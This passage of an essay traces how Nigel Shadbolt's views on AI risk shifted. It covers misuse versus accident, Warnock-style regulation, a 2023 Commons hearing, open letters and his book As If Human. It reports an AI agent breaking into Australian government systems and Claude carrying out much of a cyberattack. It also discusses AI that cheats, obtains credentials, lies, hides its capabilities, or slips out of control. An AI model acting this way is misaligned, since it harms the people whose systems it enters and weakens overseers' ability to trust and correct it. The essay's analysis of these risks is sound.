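Blaming people for AI's dangers doesn't rule out human extinction or AI getting out of control. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI researcher David Krueger (2023) expects irresponsible and negligent deployment, much as Shadbolt does, and says the people responsible should have known better. Yet he thinks the result could be human extinction, possibly through AI that has got out of control.

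In the discussion under Krueger's post, Steven Byrnes, another researcher, defended a simple distinction between catastrophes that the people who switched on the AI wanted and those they didn't. He said newcomers often assume that warnings about AI must concern the first kind, however often he explains that he means the second. Rob Bensinger added that talk of recklessness draws attention to the developers' psychology and away from the properties of the AI. A researcher who doesn't feel reckless may decide that the warning is for someone else, and a warning about "stupidity" seems even easier to dismiss in this way.

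The distinction matters in practice because the remedies differ. *Risk Areas*, a summary of a technical report on AI safety, groups dangers by what might reduce them and separates misuse from misalignment, in which the AI takes actions it knows its developer did not intend. Anthropic could ban the spies' accounts, but that would not fix a model with a harmful goal of its own. A model that faithfully does what it is told would not stop a spy from misusing it.

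Shadbolt still has a reasonable reply. "The goals of our systems are our goals", he said in 2020, and people have a duty to put those systems to good use. Even if a machine goes wrong in the way Bostrom fears, people will have decided to build it, connect it and leave it running, and people can change those decisions. Krueger also wants people to see that they could agree not to develop or deploy dangerous systems at all. The label "natural stupidity" is therefore useful advice about where to act to prevent loss of control as well as misuse.

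Advice to be less stupid is weaker where everyone already understands the risk. GovAI's *Thinking About Risks From AI*, by Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, argues that some dangers come from the competitive setting in which people build and use AI, rather than from misuse or accident. A company may cut its safety tests short because a rival is about to release a product, and a government may refuse to give up autonomous weapons because it expects its enemies to keep theirs. Shadbolt had noticed this pressure by 2020, when he worried about countries telling themselves they had to compete with Chinese AI. Urging such a company or government to be less stupid won't achieve much unless it also has some assurance that its rivals will hold back.

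## What he has said since ChatGPT

Shadbolt gave one of his clearest verdicts on generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request, in an undated interview, the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Professor Sir Nigel Shadbolt FREng FRS*. It appears to be one of six in the academy's *Engineering Responsible AI* series. He probably spoke in 2023 or early 2024, because the series introduction mentions the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the elections of 2024, and the series was online by late April 2024.

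Shadbolt said his fears "relate to misappropriation of AI by bad actors". He thought AI was no more open to misuse than any other technology, because people are the ones who use them all. He also worried that developers would run out of good data and train models on the output of other models, and he thought the public debate neglected children, the elderly and poorer countries. He most disliked the debate's "extraordinary amount of doom-mongering", which he said distracted people from managing AI here and now.

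His claim about misuse doesn't follow from his reason for it. People use both bicycles and explosives, but governments sensibly regulate explosives more strictly. A technology is more open to misuse if one person can do a lot of harm with it, needs little skill and is hard to stop. When an AI model does most of the hands-on work of a cyberattack, as Claude did for the Chinese spies in 2025, the attacker needs less skill and labour.

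The complaint about distraction is more plausible, but it assumes that attention to extinction takes attention away from everything else, which was at least partly wrong in Britain. Alarm about advanced AI helped bring about the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023 and a government institute for testing AI models. The institute's staff have spent much of their time studying whether bad actors of the kind Shadbolt worried about could use models to help them carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons.

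### The Warnock Committee and the hearing in Parliament

Shadbolt recommended the Warnock Committee as a model for regulating AI, as he had in substance before ChatGPT. The British government set up the committee, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock, in 1982, four years after the first IVF baby was born. Its members disagreed about the moral status of embryos, but in 1984 the majority proposed allowing experiments on embryos for up to 14 days after fertilisation and creating a new body to license clinics and laboratories. In 1990 Parliament passed a law along these lines, which created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority. Shadbolt valued the conversations among doctors, faith groups, regulators and the public that led up to the law. He thought they showed that people can foresee the results of a technology by talking about it.

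Hugh Milward, a Microsoft executive, also recommended the Warnock model to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee on 22 February 2023, while Shadbolt waited in the room to give his own evidence. According to UK Parliament's transcript, Milward praised Warnock for principles that had guided the science "without regulating it out of existence". He wanted Parliament to regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself.

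This is an odd lesson to draw from Warnock. The authority she proposed licenses embryo research before it begins, anyone who does such research without a licence commits a crime, and the 14-day limit applies however useful the research is. A similar law for AI might require a company to get a licence before it trained a large model, which is far more than Milward asked for. Shadbolt may have wanted something stricter than Milward did, since he told the academy that people should put limits on generative systems as well as govern particular applications. He did not say which parts of the embryology law he would copy.

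The 14-day limit on embryo research is the hardest part to copy. It was easy to check because anyone can count days and few laboratories worked on embryos. The nearest equivalent for AI is probably a limit on the computing power used to train a model, but developers keep finding ways to get better models from the same amount.

Later in the session the Conservative MP Katherine Fletcher asked about planning systems that might carry out a mission by removing all the cows, or all the people, from the planet. Google's witness, Jen Gennai, replied that people set a system's objectives, so she did not quite share the worry that it could get out of control. Shadbolt had reasoned in much the same way in 2015. Both arguments have the same weakness, since a system can cause harm while pursuing an objective that people set, as in Fletcher's example.

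The chair then asked Shadbolt whether the technology companies were "a little bit blasé". He called the panel "very informed" and said its alertness to the issues was encouraging. He said researchers had known decades ago, "in some sense", that large language models were possible, but that computing power and data were growing so fast that people should "think hard about regulation". He also rejected fatalism about neural networks that nobody can explain as a "counsel of despair", according to the Open Data Institute. He said a company could describe how its system behaves, or how it scores on standard tests, without giving away its secrets.

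### Hinton and the open letters

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks made the language models possible, reacted very differently. In May 2023 he left Google to speak freely about the risks, and said he regretted his part in how advanced AI had become, according to *“Godfather of AI” gives lecture on AI and its risks* in the student newspaper Cherwell. He had thought machines cleverer than people were 30 to 50 years away, but he no longer did. One of his reasons was that many copies of a digital model can each learn something different and then share it almost at once, which human brains cannot do.

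Shadbolt told the academy that generative AI was "just the latest variant" in a long line of methods. That view gives him little reason to change his mind about where AI is heading, but the progress since his 2015 remarks should probably have surprised him more than it did.

Three open letters have since asked people to take a side.

- In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.
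- In July 2023 the British Computer Society published a letter, which more than 1,300 people signed, calling AI a force for good and not an existential threat. Shadbolt is a former president of the society.
- In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. Hinton and Stuart Russell signed it.

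It is not clear whether Shadbolt signed any of them. If he didn't, that would be weak evidence of his view, since people who accept a risk may still dislike the wording, oppose a ban or avoid petitions.

Other British academics responded to the May 2023 statement in terms similar to his. The Science Media Centre, which gathers scientists' comments for journalists, published a selection in *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI*. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at Sheffield, said the risks came mostly from "the Natural stupidity of believing the hype". Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at the Oxford ethics institute that Shadbolt helped to set up, worried less about extinction than about people relying on AI that is "more stupid than smart". Martyn Thomas, a computer scientist at Gresham College, disagreed. He asked whether superintelligent aliens with internet access could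 find a way to eliminate humanity, and said that if nobody could prove it impossible, it was prudent to treat it as a threat.

Shadbolt hosted and introduced a panel on the question "Is the existential threat of AI overhyped?" at Jesus College on 21 November 2023, according to OxTalks. The title suggests some scepticism, but hosting the panel doesn't show that he shared it. Two weeks later, his biography for a conference in Singapore, SCAI's *Nigel SHADBOLT* (2023), listed the benchmarking of large language models among his research at Oxford. Benchmarking means setting models standard tasks and scoring their answers, so he was in a good position to see what they could do and where they went wrong. The biography doesn't include his view of their dangers.

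### *As If Human*

In *As If Human*, published in May 2024, Shadbolt and Hampson argue that people should hold AI to moral standards without believing that it has a mind. A favourable review by Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, calls them "AI Doubters". They think of AI as wires, aluminium and silicon, and dismiss the idea that a chatbot has feelings, which the Google engineer Blake Lemoine had come to believe of one in 2022. Yet they argue that we should judge what complex algorithms produce "as if they embodied moral agency". Without such a standard, the people who design, build and sell these systems could too easily blame the machine.

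One of their cases is a chess-playing robot that broke the finger of its opponent, a seven-year-old boy, at an exhibition in Moscow in July 2022. The boy reached for a piece before the robot had finished its turn, and its arm gripped his finger. Sergey Smagin, vice-president of the Russian Chess Federation, said the boy had apparently broken the safety rules.

If a grown man had done this, nobody would accept the official's excuse that the child had moved too soon. Everyone would say the man should have let go. By this test, the robot's action was clearly unacceptable. Because the robot can't be sorry or pay damages, the next step is to find the people responsible. They deployed it carelessly. Somebody built an arm that could not tell a finger from a chess piece, or could not release its grip, and somebody else sat a small child within its reach.

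John Thornhill wrote in the *Financial Times* that the authors think we should treat machines "as if humans were attached" and hold them to the same standards or higher ones. That describes the book better than its title, which suggests that the machine itself is being judged. Tom Knowles in the *Telegraph* enjoyed the authors' dry wit and their debates on questions such as whether it matters how people treat sex robots. Both remarks come from the publisher's selection of praise, so they don't show what either reviewer disliked.

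The test suits AI agents better than Shadbolt's older argument about volition. If a contractor broke into a government database to finish a job, his client would call it wrong without first asking about his inner life. We can also call it wrong that an OpenAI agent got into Australian government systems in June 2026, whether or not the agent wanted anything.

But human judgements depend heavily on intention. We treat a man who breaks a child's finger on purpose very differently from one who does it by accident, and the authors do not believe that machines have intentions. The test is also easiest to apply after an agent has acted, and it offers little help in predicting what a more capable future agent will do.

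Ethics Unwrapped reports that in the book, Shadbolt and Hampson are unsure whether artificial general intelligence will ever arrive and are certain that AI will not match human thinking soon. They ask whether machines might become conscious, take on some other attribute of life or invent their own ethics, and answer "not yet. And if ever, a long time from now".

The book's publisher, Yale University Press, lists "versatile general intelligence" with sentience, physical sensation and emotion as human characteristics that AI lacks. The same list appears in the Oxford Martin School's *Book talk* (2024), the notice for Shadbolt's conversation with Charles Godfray. OxTalks dates the conversation to 12 November 2024, but the school's page gives 25 November. The list groups general intelligence with consciousness, as Shadbolt had done before, although language models were already fairly versatile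 by 2024.

The authors fear a "disastrous and amoral future", but they think people can avoid it by applying established moral principles to AI. The dangers they name include AI-controlled weapons, biased decisions about prison sentences and the loss of privacy. They end with seven "proverbs", including that vested interests must not decide the future of humanity in private and that AI is ethical only if it embodies the best human values.

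Elsewhere they write that human values "are what protect us from machines, however smart". This is true only if somebody has built those values into the machine or can still stop a machine that lacks them. Researchers who worry about loss of control doubt that people can count on either.

### Cheating, lying and loss of control

In 2025 and early 2026 Shadbolt spoke often about data and who controls it. The Open Data Institute's 2026 webinar *In conversation with Sir Nigel Shadbolt* was about where AI companies get their training data and who gains from it. In its notice for an event with him that year, the Institute also asked how the case for open data holds up when others can exploit the openness. The question is awkward for Shadbolt, who spent years persuading governments to publish their data, and it extends his old worry about digital elites.

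In February 2026 he spoke at Kellogg College on "What would happen if AI were human?". That month Michael Wooldridge, another Oxford professor of AI, warned that commercial pressure was leading companies to release AI before they had tested it properly. He thought this could lead to a disaster, such as a deadly software update for self-driving cars, that would be like the burning of the *Hindenburg* in 1937, which destroyed public confidence in airships. Like Shadbolt, Wooldridge worried about careless deployment, but he blamed competition more than stupidity.

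Shadbolt went further on 7 October 2026, when he told Shao he had three concerns about AI. The first was misuse, including cyberattacks, fraud and biological weapons. He said that the capabilities that speed up drug discovery could also help malicious people, and he seemed to have dropped the view that AI is no more open to misuse than other technologies.

His second concern was that AI systems may pursue the goals people give them in ways their developers had not anticipated. Highly capable systems could "cheat, hack into systems or obtain credentials". This concern is close to Russell's warning and very different from the claim that bad actors are the problem, because it applies even when the user has honest intentions and the developer has taken reasonable care.

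The third was that advanced AI might become difficult to control. Shao writes that Shadbolt was not primarily focused on existential risk from superintelligence but wanted researchers to keep studying recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop ever more capable versions of themselves. Bostrom made this process central to his argument in 2014. This is Shao's paraphrase, so the emphasis may not be exactly Shadbolt's.

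Shadbolt also said that technical safeguards and regulation might not be enough, and that developers should encode shared values in the systems. He hoped that different societies could agree on some of these values, and saw parallels between Western ethics and Confucian thought. He asked how anyone could be confident that a model "can't be persuaded" to start cheating, lying or "pretending to be less capable than it is". A system that hides its abilities would undermine the benchmarks he had wanted companies to publish. The word "persuaded" suggests that somebody is doing the persuading, so even here he may have been thinking partly of a person who misleads the model.

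### Before and after

| Subject | Before ChatGPT | Since ChatGPT | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| General intelligence | Possible in principle, but very far away | In 2024, unsure it will ever arrive | Kept, at least until 2024 |
| Machine volition | Machines have no selves and will not turn on us of their own volition | In 2024, AI lacks sentience; in 2026, it may pursue assigned goals in unexpected ways | Kept |
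| Misuse | A main danger, together with careless deployment | His main fear in the academy's interview and the first of three in 2026 | Kept |
| Existential risk | Possible, for example from simple killer drones | Doom-mongering is a distraction; by 2026, loss of control is worth studying | Changed |
| Regulation | Treaties, human oversight and the embryology model | The Warnock model, international cooperation and values within the systems | Kept, with more emphasis on values |

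He has said something in public about each of these subjects, but his views on some are poorly documented. Since 2024, for example, he has said little in public about whether general intelligence is near. What he told Shao about "highly capable systems" is consistent with believing either that today's models are already general or that they are still a long way from it.

The row on volition does not show how Shadbolt's emphasis changed. In 2015 he already accepted that machines might do unexpected things if people inadvertently gave them control, so he could worry about agents that cheat without abandoning his old view. But in 2026 he treated unexpected behaviour as a concern of its own, no longer as a qualification to an argument about human folly. His call for values in AI systems is less of a departure than it may look, because he and Hampson had already written in 2024 that AI should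 embody the best human values.

The clearest change is in how he talks about loss of control. In the academy's interview he complained that talk of doom distracted people from the present, but by October 2026 he wanted researchers to study machines that improve themselves. He could still say that the earlier warnings were exaggerated and that the evidence has since changed, because AI agents are now breaking into real systems. If so, he has changed his mind for a good reason, but others were right to want work on control to start before any such incidents.
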